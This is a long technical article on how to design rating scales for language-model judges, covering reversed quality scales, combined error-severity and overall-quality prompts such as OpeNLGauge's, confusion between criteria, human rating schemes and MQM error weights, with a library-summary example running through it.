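On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit for consistency (whether the source supports the summary's claims) and their largest for coherence or relevance. The seventh, gpt-5.4, had its largest deficit (0.087) for consistency. On BiGGen Bench, tasks about other people's beliefs and intentions were among the three most affected types for six judges, while tasks that test whether a response sticks to the material supplied were the least affected.

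Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge is steadier when it can check a text against something outside itself, and that the number may have more influence when the judge has to form its own standard of coherence. This is consistent with the results on JudgeBench, where each answer is right or wrong and the deficits were smallest overall. It doesn't explain the results on BiGGen Bench, where safety was the second most affected type although its criteria are fairly explicit, and reasoning was little affected although it is open-ended. Testing the idea properly would require rewriting the rubrics for the same set of tasks.

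For the library summary, this would make the faithfulness rating fairly safe, because the judge can compare the summary with the notice. A rating of how well the summary reads would be more at risk.

Reversing the scale had less effect on rankings than on single ratings. Kim and colleagues ranked the summarisation systems in SummEval by average score, then used Kendall's correlation to compare the change in ranking under reversal with the change in a plain rerun. The difference ranged from −0.016 to 0.085, so for most judges reversal changed the ranking hardly more than a rerun did. On BiGGen Bench, the top system changed with the scale's direction for two of the seven judges. However, that benchmark covers only four systems, so a single swapped pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67.

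### Averaging the two directions

To fix this, Kim and colleagues propose running both prompts, converting the reversed rating, and averaging the two ratings. This can work for some kinds of error but not others.

Suppose a judge picks numbers one point too high on either scale. A summary that deserves a 4 gets a 5 on the usual scale. On the reversed scale it deserves a 2 and gets a 3, which converts to 3. The average of 5 and 3 is 4, so the bias cancels out. It doesn't fully cancel at the ends of the scale. A summary that deserves a 5 can't get more than 5 on the usual scale, but on the reversed scale it gets a 2, which converts to 4, so the average is 4.5.

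Suppose the judge ignores the words and writes the same number k both times. The average is (k + (6 − k))/2 = 3, whatever k is. Averaging therefore gives every text the middle rating and loses any information the usual scale carried.

The averages usually matched human judgments slightly better than a single run did. On SummEval and BiGGen Bench, the correlation with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040. The other three benchmarks tested whether the judge preferred the right response, and accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases and fell in two. Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 82.8% to 85.9%.

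But averaging two runs often beats using one even without reversal, because it reduces random variation and breaks ties. Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison for the four open-weight judges by giving every method two runs. The mixed average did not clearly beat both two usual runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. For Gemma on RewardBench, it was 2.8 points better than two usual runs but only 0.2 points better than two reversed runs. On SummEval, Gemma did slightly worse with the mixed average than with two usual runs.

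In the same figures, two runs with the reversed scale agreed better with the human ratings or correct answers than two runs with the usual scale in ten of the 20 combinations, and worse in the other ten. Reversing the scale therefore changed many ratings without making these four judges consistently less accurate. Both measures depend on how the ratings rank the texts, so they would not detect a general shift towards harsher or milder ratings.

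A team with the budget for two runs can reasonably mix directions, but this has no proven advantage over repeating the better direction. Mixing is more useful for diagnosing problems, since a person should probably look at any text whose two ratings are far apart.

### Is a reversed quality scale a fair test?

A scale on which 1 is excellent and 5 is very poor is unusual, and people have trouble with such scales too. In *Does Response Scale Format Affect the Answering of Personality Scales?*, Rammstedt and Krebs (2007) gave the same people a ten-item personality questionnaire twice, about three weeks apart. The first time, the eight-point scale ran from 1 at the negative end to 8 at the positive end. The second time, the scale started with the positive end for everyone. Half of them still had the positive end labelled 8, and their answers stayed the same on average. The other half had the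 positive end labelled 1, and the means, the spread of the answers and the correlations between them all changed significantly.

People therefore seem to cope well with a change of layout but badly with a number that contradicts its verbal label. A review of survey research, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, advises making numerical labels reinforce the meaning of verbal ones. Hartley and Betts quote a participant in one of their studies who answered 9 to every question after misreading which end of the scale meant "clear". That participant noticed the mistake after reading the debriefing and corrected every answer, but others who made the same mistake may never have noticed it.

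The human parallel weakens one conclusion that Kim and colleagues draw, that sensitivity to direction undermines standard ratings. A judge that makes mistakes when 1 means excellent may still rate well when 5 does, just as a good typist makes mistakes on a keyboard with two keys swapped. The test does show that the numbers are more than arbitrary names for the levels, which matters most to writers planning an unusual scale.

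Austrian schools grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the models that Kubesch and colleagues tested had to use that scale. At best, 32.8% of their final grades matched the human expert's. The experiment had no version with 5 as the best grade, so it is unclear whether the scale's direction contributed to the errors.

A high number doesn't always mean severe, either. US emergency departments widely use the Emergency Severity Index, which, as *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) explains, runs from 1 for the most acute patients to 5 for the least. Level 5 is for people who need only something like a repeat prescription, so a model that treated 5 as most severe would assign a dying patient to that level. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) includes a prompt that states both ends, "1 = most critical, 5 = least urgent". The prompt also asks for the "highest-acuity level"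 that fits, which is clearer than "highest level" because that could mean either 1 or 5.

### Other reversed scales

The closest thing to a reversed severity scale is an experiment in *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which gave psychological questionnaires to language models. One was the Beck Depression Inventory, whose 21 questions each have four answers numbered 0 to 3, with higher numbers meaning more severe depression. A second version reversed the order of the answers and renumbered them, so that higher numbers meant less severe depression.

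After conversion, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell significantly, enough to change their severity band, while Qwen's rose slightly. Random variation is an unlikely cause, since the models had answered each version thousands of times. A tendency to choose high numbers would produce such a fall, because it raises the score when 3 is the worst answer and lowers it when 3 is the best. A tendency to choose the last answer in the list would have the same effect, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The models were also answering about themselves or a persona, which is a different task from rating a text. And since the inventory dates from 1961, they may have learned its usual numbering in training.

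*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) swapped the ends of an agreement scale on which 1 had meant "agree" and 5 "disagree", and ChatGPT's personality scores changed a lot. The paper contrasts this with people, citing Rammstedt and Krebs as evidence that the order of the options does not affect human answers. Their experiment supports that claim about order, but people in it did change their answers when the numbers contradicted the words, so ChatGPT and people differ less than the paper suggests.

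A model can also reverse a verbal scale. *LMLPA* (2024), another personality test for language models, asked GPT-4-Turbo to what extent it wrote text that could seem disrespectful. When the options ran from "always" to "never", the model replied that it never did. When the list was reversed, it replied that it always tried to be respectful. The two replies mean the same thing, but software that extracted only the keyword would record opposite ratings. In the second reply, the model had switched to rating how respectful it was, so the good answer was at the other end of the scale. A judge asked to rate an error's severity could make the same mistake by explaining that the error is trivial and then giving a 5 for the quality of the sentence. A short written reason next to each rating makes such mistakes visible.

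### What follows for severity scales

The scale that most prompt writers want for errors, on which 5 is most severe, differs from the reversed scale that Kim and colleagues tested. On their reversed scale, a high number was bad and also meant less of the quality named in the prompt. On a severity scale, a high number is bad but means more of the named quality. This table separates the two features, with faithfulness as the example:

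| The judge rates | A 5 means | Is a high number good? | Does a high number mean more of the named quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Completely faithful | Yes | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Not at all faithful | No | No |
| Unfaithfulness | Completely unfaithful | No | Yes |
| Unfaithfulness | Not at all unfaithful | Yes | No |

Kim and colleagues compared scales like those in the first two rows, where both features change together. An ordinary severity scale belongs in the third row. If judges have learned that high means good, they should do worse on severity ratings, much as they did on the reversed quality ratings. If they have learned that high means more, "5 = most severe" should be easy for them, and the triage scale, where 1 is most severe, should be difficult. An experiment with scales from all four rows could distinguish between these explanations.

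Jo and colleagues found that toxicity ratings were highly sensitive, but their experiment does not show whether the direction of the scale was the cause. They never reversed the direction, and toxicity was the only one-sided quality they tested, so its one-sidedness could also explain the result.

There is thus no good evidence against the usual severity scale, and its familiarity is an advantage. The results are a reason not to reverse it just for neatness, for example to make high numbers good everywhere in a prompt. Suppose a prompt for the library summary made 1 the most severe rating, but the judge kept using high numbers for severe errors out of habit. It would still give the window repairs a 2 and the wrong reopening date a 4. On the reversed scale, the harmless slip about the repairs would then look serious, and the wrong date, which sends people to a locked door, would look minor.

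If a later calculation needs high numbers to mean good, software can subtract each severity rating from 6 after the judge has finished. The judge can then use the familiar direction, and the subtraction introduces no errors. The choice is harder for an established scale such as the triage index, because a model may have learned its levels from medical texts that use the official numbering. For such a scale, it is probably better to start with the official direction and state in the prompt what both ends mean.

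## Asking for error severity and overall quality in one prompt

A library that publishes summaries of its notices could use two kinds of rating from a judge. An editor correcting a summary needs a list of its errors, with the worst ones marked. Someone comparing this month's summaries with last month's needs one overall score for each. A single prompt can ask for both, which is cheaper than two prompts and lets the judge base the overall score on the errors it has just found. But the judge then has to keep the two scales separate, and a high rating usually means a serious error on one and a good summary on the other.

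### How OpeNLGauge rates a text

Kartáč and colleagues built their evaluation system, OpeNLGauge, around a prompt that asks for both error severity and overall quality. Five open-weight models independently rate each text on one aspect of quality at a time, such as faithfulness or fluency. The models are Command R+, Gemma 2, Mistral Large 2, Nemotron (a version of Llama 3.1) and Qwen 2.5.

Each model reads the source material and the text, then lists the errors that affect the aspect being judged. For every error, it quotes the words at fault, explains the problem and rates the severity from 1 (least severe) to 5 (most severe). It then chooses an overall label, from Unacceptable to Excellent, and explains the choice. A text without errors must get Excellent.

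Kartáč and colleagues ask for the error list before the overall label, so that the errors and their severities are in the reply when the model chooses the label. They intended the list to work as a form of step-by-step reasoning.

The system then converts the five overall labels to numbers and averages them. A sixth model, Llama 3.3, merges the five lists of errors and keeps the highest severity when several models report the same error.

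One sample in the paper is an airport description that a text-generation system wrote from a small set of data. It makes claims about the airport's size and location that the data don't support, and this error has a severity of 4. An unsupported claim about the airport's air services has a severity of 3. The overall score for faithfulness is "Poor (2/5)". The prompt asks only for the word, so the number is probably there to help readers of the paper. The severity of 4 and the overall score of 2 both mean that something is badly wrong.

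### The trouble with two verbal scales

Kartáč and colleagues first used categorical scales for both error severity and the overall score, but they report in a footnote that "LLMs sometimes confused the error severity scale with the overall score scale". They therefore switched severity to integers and kept adjectives for the overall score.

The only indication of how often this happened is the word "sometimes". The paper has no count, no example of a confused reply and no list of the original severity words. Later experiments used Neutral, Minor, Moderate, Major and Critical, but the original words may have been different. Knowing them would help because a judge is unlikely to call a whole text "Minor", whereas "Acceptable" or "Bad" could describe either an error or a text.

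Kartáč and colleagues also do not specify in the footnote what kind of confusion occurred, and there are at least three possibilities.

- A judge borrows a label when it uses a word from one scale on the other, for example by giving the claim about air services a severity of "Poor".
- A judge swaps direction when it treats the good end of a scale as the bad end. It might give the worse airport error a 2, meaning two out of five for quality, when it should give a 4.
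- A judge copies a rating when it carries a label over from one scale to the other. Having just written a severity of 4, it might write 4 again for the overall score.

The labels affect which of these mistakes can happen and whether anyone will notice them. The table shows one example of each mistake for the airport description, under all four pairings of words and integers. The correct ratings list the two severities first, then the overall score.

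| Overall score | Severity | Correct ratings | Borrowed label | Swapped direction | Copied rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Integers | 4, 3, Poor | Severity "Poor" | Severities 2 and 3 | Overall 4 |
| Words | Words | Major, Moderate, Poor | Severity "Poor" | Severities Minor and Moderate | Overall "Major" |
| Integers | Integers | 4, 3, 2 | None, since the labels are the same | Overall 4 | Overall 4 |
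| Integers | Words | Major, Moderate, 2 | Severity 2 | Overall 4 | Overall "Major" |

Software can catch a label that is not on the scale, such as a severity of "Poor" or an overall score of "Major", but not a valid label that is wrong. Using integers for both scales is the riskiest pairing because every mistake in the table then produces a valid label.

Swapping the scales and copying the severity score are also hard to tell apart. In this example, the correct overall score is 2. Swapping turns it into 6 − 2 = 4, and copying the severity of the worse error also gives 4. The two mistakes will often give the same score, because texts with severe errors tend to get low overall scores, so the highest severity and the overall score tend to add up to about 6. Another sample in the paper, a garbled summary, has a severity of 5 and an overall score of "Unacceptable (1/5)", so both mistakes would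 give a 5. A text with many small errors would show which mistake the judge made. If each error had a severity of 2 and the correct overall score was also 2, swapping would give 4, but copying would give the correct 2 by accident.

When both scales use words, reversing a scale's direction is the least likely mistake, because hardly anyone would use "Major" to mean that an error is slight. A judge can more easily use a word from one scale on the other, since both ratings call for a word of judgment. Software can at least detect this mistake if the two scales have no words in common.

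Kartáč and colleagues settled on digits for error severity and words for overall quality, which makes it easy to spot a rating copied from one scale to the other. But a judge can still read the severity scale backwards and give a serious error a 2, or translate a severity of 4 into an overall rating of "Good". Someone would have to read the judge's explanations to notice either mistake.

For the same reason, the footnote most likely refers to borrowed words. Researchers looking through replies can spot a wrong word more easily than a wrong rating with a valid label. This is only an inference, but if it is right, other kinds of confusion could have gone unnoticed before and after the switch to integers.

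### Trying the other pairings

Kartáč and colleagues compared their standard prompt with the three other pairings on two sets of human ratings. QAGS contains 474 news summaries rated for consistency with the source, and TopicalChat contains chatbot replies rated on four aspects. They measured how much the rank correlation with the human ratings changed.

| | Severity in integers | Severity in words |
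|---|---|---|
| **Overall score in words** | The standard prompt | Ensemble average differs by −0.015 on QAGS and 0.012 on TopicalChat |
| **Overall score in integers** | Little effect on the ensemble average | Little effect on the ensemble average |

The ensemble averages the five models. Its correlations under the standard prompt were 0.69 on QAGS and 0.65 on TopicalChat, so differences of 0.015 and 0.012 are very small.

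Each prompt did slightly better on one dataset, but which one depends on how the differences were calculated. Kartáč and colleagues describe the figures as differences between the original prompt and the changed one, which suggests that they subtracted the changed prompt's correlation from the original's. A negative number would then mean that the changed prompt did better. On this reading, the prompt with two verbal scales did slightly better than the standard one on the summaries and slightly worse on the chatbot replies. If the subtraction went the other way, these results are reversed.

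Individual models varied more. These are the differences when both scales used words:

| Judge | QAGS average | TopicalChat average | Largest single difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | −0.004 | 0.015 | 0.093 (engagingness) |
| Gemma 2 | −0.010 | 0.011 | 0.062 (coherence) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.032 (groundedness) |
| Nemotron | −0.074 | −0.017 | −0.093 (one half of QAGS) |
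| Qwen 2.5 | −0.032 | −0.009 | −0.044 (one half of QAGS) |
| Ensemble | −0.015 | 0.012 | −0.032 (one half of QAGS) |

The averages hide some large changes in opposite directions. For Command R+, the difference was 0.093 for engagingness and −0.089 for groundedness, which is how well a reply uses the facts supplied. Averaging over five models hides even more, because their gains and losses partly cancel out.

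Kartáč and colleagues call the effect on some individual models and aspects "dramatic". No difference in the version with two verbal scales exceeds 0.093, so the largest effects were presumably in the versions with an integer for the overall score. That would make sense, because those versions changed the labels of the rating used to calculate the correlation. The choice of labels could therefore matter a lot for a team that uses one judge instead of five.

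### Why the confusion could still be there

The correlations test only the overall scores, so these small differences don't rule out problems with using two verbal scales. A judge could give every error a severity of "Poor" and still correlate perfectly with the human ratings if it chose the right overall labels.

In the human evaluation, five experts checked the errors that OpeNLGauge found in 40 texts about basketball games. They judged 83% of the marked passages to be real errors and 63% of the explanations to be fully correct, but they did not check whether the severities were right either. The paper therefore has no measure of how accurate the severities are under any pairing, including the recommended one.

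Even confusion in the overall scores could go unnoticed if it was rare. Suppose a judge reverses a random share p of its overall scores, and its scores are centred on Fair. If its ordinary (Pearson) correlation with human ratings was r, it becomes

r′ = (1 − 2p) r.

The ensemble's Pearson correlation on QAGS is 0.68, and reversing 1% of the scores would lower it by only 0.014. The differences in the experiment are about that size and could easily be due to chance. If only one of the five models made this mistake, the effect on the ensemble would be even smaller.

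The ensemble protects overall scores much better than it protects severities. Suppose all five models find both errors in the library summary. Four of them give "window repairs" a 2 and the wrong reopening date a 4, but the fifth reverses the scale and gives them a 4 and a 2. Because the system keeps the highest severity for each error, both end up with a 4, and the harmless slip looks as bad as the serious error. Keeping the median severity would prevent this.

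### How much severities affect the overall score

If judges based their overall scores closely on the error severities, confused severities would affect those scores too. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) tested whether they do in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, using three of OpeNLGauge's models and a similar prompt. After a judge rated a text, they edited the severities in its reply and had it write the overall score again. In other runs, they had a language model rewrite the explanations to sound more or less serious, either leaving the severities unchanged or editing them too.

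The table shows how often the overall score changed when every error became two points milder or two points more severe. The figures are averages over three datasets, two of summaries and one of stories.

| Judge | Numbers: milder | Numbers: more severe | Explanations: milder | Explanations: more severe | Both: milder | Both: more severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 26% | 24% | 42% | 31% | 64% | 44% |
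| Gemma 2 | 35% | 59% | 38% | 34% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31% | 45% | 38% | 20% | 64% | 60% |

Changing only the severity numbers by two points, half the length of the scale, usually left the overall score unchanged. Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the judges often ignored the numbers and relied more on how serious the explanations sounded. The table supports this for milder errors, but when the errors became more severe, Gemma's and Qwen's scores changed more with the numbers than with the explanations.

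The overall score has only five levels, so a text may still deserve a Fair after its errors become somewhat worse. A stricter test added an error that covered the whole text, with a severity of 5 and an explanation that it "completely compromises the quality of this text". The prompt for stories defined a severity of 5 as a problem that makes the story unusable, so the overall score should have dropped to the lowest level. The score changed for only 19% to 44% of the stories, depending on the judge. Some stories may already have had the lowest score, but the effect was also limited for summaries, where the score changed in 24% to 71% of cases.

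When Nemotron rated the consistency of summaries, making every error one point milder lowered the overall score for about 10% of the summaries that had started with the highest score. These drops look more like general inconsistency than the result of confusing severity with quality. A judge that treated severity ratings as quality scores could also produce them, because it would treat a lower number as worse quality. But the scores also dropped when only the explanations changed, and they recovered when the errors became milder still.

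These results make the experiment with the four pairings easier to understand. If a judge's overall score depends only loosely on its severity ratings, changing the severity labels will have little effect on that score, whether or not the judge uses the labels properly.

A judge may list real errors that aren't the reason for its overall score. In tests by Terentowicz and colleagues, removing all but one of the errors from the judge's list changed the overall score only about a third of the time. An editor who sees a summary rated Fair with one serious error therefore can't be sure it would have been rated Good without that error.

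### Confusing one aspect of quality with another

Judges can also confuse the criteria they are rating. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao et al., 2024) reports this in GPT-3.5's ratings of news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. The model's ratings for one aspect sometimes agreed better with human ratings for a different aspect than with human ratings for the same one. Its ratings for the four aspects were much more similar to one another than human experts' ratings were, and its explanations included remarks about aspects the prompt had not asked about.

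To test this properly, Hu and colleagues damaged texts in ways that should affect only one aspect, together with any broader aspect that includes it. One of their texts is a summary of a conversation in which Josh wants to buy a tablet. Adding spelling mistakes should lower its ratings for grammar and fluency but not for agreement with the conversation. Changing the tablet to a smartphone should do the reverse. For each kind of damage and each aspect, they calculated the average fall in the judge's score,

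D = (1/N) Σ [M(x) − M(p(x))],

where M(x) is the score for an original text, M(p(x)) is the score for its damaged version, and N is the number of texts. D should be clearly positive for the damaged aspect and zero for unrelated ones.

Hu and colleagues used 18 kinds of damage and 1,000 texts to test judges, and found that all of them, even GPT-4, confused aspects of quality with one another. Vague instructions were not the only cause, since the researchers had collected definitions of the aspects from about 300 papers and written clearer ones before the test. The models are now old, so current judges may do better, but the method would work just as well on them.

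Kartáč and colleagues say they added some of the rules in their prompt because of this problem. Under one rule, the model must report only errors that affect the requested aspect and ignore other named aspects. Removing all the rules lowered the ensemble's correlation with human ratings by up to 5.6 percentage points, though results improved for some models and aspects. Because the removed rules included others, such as not using outside knowledge, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rule about aspects.

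Confusion between aspects can distort severities too. One prompt by Terentowicz and colleagues includes a sample explanation for each severity level. In the sample for level 1, a statement lacks context, but the severity is low because its numbers are accurate and the requested aspect is factual consistency. The sample for level 2 similarly describes a problem that has more to do with completeness. In both, a problem that mainly belongs to another aspect is listed with a low severity, when the judge should perhaps have left it out. A severity of 1 or 2 can then mean either a small error or an error of the wrong kind.

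In the library example, a judge rating faithfulness might list a clumsy phrase with a severity of 1. An editor would probably not mind the extra entry, but it would inflate a count of faithfulness errors. To prevent this, the prompt can include an instruction to leave out problems unrelated to faithfulness, even minor ones.

Sometimes the prompt itself mixes up the aspects. The story prompt that Terentowicz and colleagues print has a placeholder for the aspect in its opening instructions, but the later steps always refer to coherence. If the models received it in this form, a judge rating relevance had to list relevance errors and then score the story's coherence. The printed version may be a partly filled-in template, but anyone who reuses a prompt for several aspects should check that the error severities and the overall score refer to the same aspect.

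### How people use two scales

Human raters also often give two kinds of rating. In *Error Span Annotation*, they rate the severity of each error with a word and the overall quality with a number. A word such as "major" can't be mistaken for a score out of 100, so raters can't use a label from the wrong scale or copy one rating as the other. They also mark errors and score the passage in separate actions on a screen, whereas a language model writes both ratings in one stream of text.

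Marking the errors first is meant to make the overall score more careful, much as the error list does in OpeNLGauge. In a test with 13 sets of English-to-German translations, the scheme ranked 74 of the 78 pairs of sets in the same order as an earlier expert evaluation. Repeating the experts' more expensive method, MQM, also matched the earlier order on 74 pairs. Ratings from an earlier campaign, in which people scored passages without marking errors, did clearly worse. The raters were different people in each case, so marking errors may not account for the whole improvement.

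People's overall scores don't simply follow from the errors they mark, either. One group of raters marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage and gave an average score of 81.8. A second group marked an average of 1.00 errors per passage but gave a slightly higher average score of 84.5. The share of major errors was similar, at 37% and 32%. The second group evidently noticed or reported more problems without thinking the translations were worse.

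The loose connection that Terentowicz and colleagues found between severities and overall scores is therefore not unique to language models, and it can be reasonable if the overall score reflects merits as well as errors. The comparison is limited, though, because two groups of people can have different habits, while Terentowicz and colleagues changed the severities within a single reply and often saw no effect.

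Researchers have applied this kind of scheme to language-model judges. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a variant of a prompt called GEMBA-ESA, adds worked examples in several languages, and measures how well the passages the models mark match those that human annotators mark.

Television engineers separated quality from faults long before language models existed. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.500, on how viewers should rate pictures, has a quality scale and an impairment scale:

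| Grade | Quality | Impairment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | Imperceptible |
| 4 | Good | Perceptible, but not annoying |
| 3 | Fair | Slightly annoying |
| 2 | Poor | Annoying |
| 1 | Bad | Very annoying |

The two scales share no labels, and the impairment labels describe how a fault affects the viewer. The best grade on both is 5, so nobody has to remember that one is reversed. This works because the impairment scale rates how little a fault shows. If the same scale were called "severity", 5 would mean least severe, and judges are unreliable when a number means the opposite of what it usually does on that kind of scale. It is therefore safer for a prompt writer to borrow the wording than the numbering.

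### Comparing the remedies

Using different types of label for the two scales, as Kartáč and colleagues did, takes no extra work. They did not count the confused replies before and after the change, so their experience is a good reason to try it but does not prove that it works. A judge could still read the severity numbers backwards, so the prompt should state what both 1 and 5 mean, as theirs does.

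Different ranges can also distinguish two numerical scales. Kartáč and colleagues trained a smaller model on OpeNLGauge's ratings and had it give overall scores from 0 to 100, in steps of five. A severity of 1 to 4 copied into the overall score would be easy to spot because it isn't a valid score, but a 5 could go unnoticed. A prompt could use these ranges without any training, though a judge might still confuse whether a high number is good or bad.

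If both scales use words, the natural choice is to give each scale different ones. In their experiments, Kartáč and colleagues used severity words that don't overlap with the overall labels, though "Neutral" is an odd name for an error. Terentowicz and colleagues call the lowest level "Suggestion", which is clearer, and describe every level. For example, a Minor error is small and "doesn't hinder understanding", and a Critical one causes confusion or miscommunication.

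The two vocabularies are harder to keep apart when the prompt also describes the overall levels. One of Hu and colleagues' fluency scales defines a 4 as having only some "minor" problems and a 2 as having "major" grammatical errors. If the prompt also used Minor and Major for severity, the same words would appear in both scales. The overlap could help by connecting the two ratings, but it could also encourage a judge to answer "Major" when asked for an overall score. Describing the overall levels by their effect on the reader avoids this problem. For the library summary, Fair could mean that one error might mislead a visitor.

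The most thorough remedy is to use separate calls, with the first prompt asking for errors and severities and the second asking for an overall score. If the second prompt doesn't include the first reply, the judge cannot copy from it or mix up the two sets of labels, but it also loses the benefit of having looked for errors first. In a study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings of summaries had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.40 when it gave only a score and 0.52 when it analysed the summary before scoring. The loss may be smaller with current models, many of which reason before they answer.

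A compromise is to give the second call the list of errors and explanations but remove the severities. The judge can then consider the errors but has no severity labels to copy. This requires a second call for every text, which includes the source material again. No experiment has yet compared how often judges confuse the two scales with separate calls and with a single prompt, so it is unclear whether the second call is worthwhile.

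For most purposes, it is sensible to start with a single prompt that uses integers for severity and words for the overall score. Field names such as "Error severity (5 = worst)" and "Overall faithfulness" also help, because they are harder to mix up than "Rating" and "Score". The software should reject any label that doesn't belong to its scale, ask again, and count how often this happens, which the footnote doesn't report.

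Separate calls make more sense when the severity ratings directly trigger an action. If the library automatically blocks any summary with an error of severity 4 or 5, a judge that reads the scale backwards would let the wrong reopening date through, even if its overall scores were good. If the ratings only help an editor find errors, an occasional mistake matters much less, because the editor will read the explanation beside the number.

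## Turning labels into scores that can be combined

Software cannot average "Fair" and "Good" until someone decides which number each word stands for. Before a library can compare this month's summaries with last month's, someone also has to decide how to combine the ratings of several judges and how much each error should count.

### From five words to one number

Kartáč and colleagues take a simple average of their five models' overall scores. Suppose the models rate the library summary Fair, Good, Good, Poor and Good. If Unacceptable counts as 1 and Excellent as 5, the average is

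(3 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 4)/5 = 3.4.

Rescaling gives (3.4 − 1)/4 = 0.6, or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Five ratings from 1 to 5 add up to a whole number from 5 to 25, so their average can take 21 values. On the scale from 0 to 100, these values are exactly five points apart. The smaller model that Kartáč and colleagues trained also gives its scores in steps of five points, so if they rescaled the averages as above, rounding to the nearest five lost no information.

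A missing answer can distort an average. If the model that answered Poor had returned an unreadable reply, the other four would average 3.75, or 69 out of 100, and the summary would seem better only because the lowest score was missing. Asking that judge again is safer than averaging the remaining scores.

You can find the median without assigning numbers to the words, because it depends only on their order. In this example, the median is Good. But the median of five ratings is always one of the scale's five words, so many texts would tie.

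Kartáč and colleagues also use the average to decide which lists of errors to keep. They discard a model's list if the model's score is at least two standard deviations and at least one point from the average. With five models, this can happen only when the other four agree exactly and the fifth is at least two levels away. The score still counts towards the average after the list is discarded, so a text can lose points for a problem that never appears in the final list of errors.

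### Whether the steps are equal

Scoring the labels 1 to 5 assumes that the step from Unacceptable to Poor is as large as the step from Good to Excellent. This assumption makes no difference when one judge ranks individual texts, since any increasing set of numbers gives the same order, but it matters when someone averages the ratings.

Suppose one system's two summaries are rated Excellent and Unacceptable, and another system's two are both rated Fair. If the labels are scored from 1 to 5 in equal steps, both systems average 3. Now suppose an unacceptable summary is much worse than a poor one, so Poor should be nearer to Fair than to Unacceptable. If Unacceptable moves down to 0 and the other scores stay the same, the first system averages 2.5 and the second still averages 3.

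*Intervals between response choices on a single-item measure of quality of life* (Henchoz, Meylan and Santos-Eggimann, 2016) gives some evidence about where people place such words. In the study, 4,614 people aged 68 or older in French-speaking Switzerland rated their quality of life with one of five labels and answered 28 detailed questions, from which the researchers calculated a score out of 100. They averaged the scores for each label and rescaled the averages to run from 1 to 5. The table also includes values from an earlier study of self-rated health that the paper cites.

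| Label | Equal steps | Quality of life | Self-rated health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Fair | 2 | 2.05 | 2 |
| Good | 3 | 3.58 | 3.7 |
| Very good | 4 | 4.70 | 4.5 |
| Excellent | 5 | 5.00 | 5 |

Very good and Excellent are close together, while Fair and Good are far apart. On the quality-of-life values, one Excellent rating and one Poor rating average 3.00, but two Good ratings average 3.58. If the labels were equally spaced, both pairs would have the same average.

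These numbers don't transfer directly to a judge's labels. Only 29 people chose Poor, so its position is uncertain, and the scale has Very good instead of OpeNLGauge's Unacceptable. The spacing may also depend on the statistical method. Henchoz and colleagues mention another study of self-rated health that used a different method and found almost equal steps between labels.

People disagree about how bad "unacceptable" is. *The Perceived Favorableness of Selected Scale Anchors and Response Alternatives* (Matthews, Wright and colleagues, 1978) reports how 51 American soldiers rated phrases from −5 (most unfavourable) to +5 (most favourable). "Unacceptable" averaged −2.67, with answers from −5 to 0 and a standard deviation of 1.38. "Completely unacceptable" averaged −4.90, with a standard deviation of only 0.36. A prompt that defines "Unacceptable", as OpeNLGauge's does, should remove some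 of this vagueness.

Matthews and colleagues warn against using their averages to score questionnaires and recommend them only for choosing labels. Their averages would allow a five-label scale with fairly even steps of 1.8 to 2.3 points: highly acceptable (4.04), moderately acceptable (2.28), borderline (0.00), moderately unacceptable (−2.34) and highly unacceptable (about −4.3). It is unknown whether a language model would space these phrases the same way.

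People may also pay less attention to words once those words are on a scale. *Graphic Scaling of Qualitative Terms* (1986) studied engineers' labels for picture and sound quality, with participants in five areas of the United States and in Rome, and concluded that the labels form an ordinal scale, not an interval one. But *On the Use of Graphic Scales in Modern Listening Tests* reports three experiments in which listeners used a scale with such labels almost as if the steps were equal, perhaps because they ignored the words. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation, 2011* (2011), a review of rating methods, likewise found that slightly uneven labels did not affect people's ratings.

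Equal steps are therefore a defensible default, particularly if the prompt lists the words as five levels of one scale. No spacing can give one system a lower average than another if its share of ratings is at least as large at every threshold: Poor or better, Fair or better, Good or better, and Excellent. If it leads at some thresholds and trails at others, the team can recalculate the averages with a few plausible spacings to see whether the ranking changes. If a lead disappears when Unacceptable is scored 0 instead of 1, the result depends on how much worse the team considers an unacceptable summary than a poor one, and more ratings won't settle that.

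### How much each error should count

Severities raise the same problem in a sharper form, because one serious error can matter more than many small ones. Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, sets out the usual weights in MQM, the scheme for marking translation errors. A neutral error costs nothing, a minor one costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. Each kind of error, such as terminology or grammar, can also have its own weight, which is normally 1. The total penalty is

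penalty = Σ (weight of the kind of error × weight of its severity),

where the sum runs over all the errors in the text.

Suppose a judge instead rates severity from 1 to 5, with 2 for a minor error, 4 for a major one and 5 for a critical one, and the software simply adds up these ratings. The two methods can then rank the same texts in opposite orders:

| Errors in the text | MQM weights | Sum of the severity ratings |
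|---|---|---|
| One major and two minor | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
| One critical | 25 | 5 |

The text with the critical error scores far worse than the other under MQM weights, but better under the plain sum. Three minor errors (2 + 2 + 2 = 6) are enough to outweigh a critical one in the plain sum, whereas under MQM it would take 26. The FACET system uses a plain sum of this kind.

The severity ratings may be sensible, since a 5 only has to be worse than a 4, but it is a mistake to use the rating itself as the penalty. Software can keep the judge's scale and look up a separate weight for each level before adding. MQM's weights are a reasonable starting point, though they are conventions. A five-level scale also needs a weight for moderate errors, which MQM's four levels do not include.

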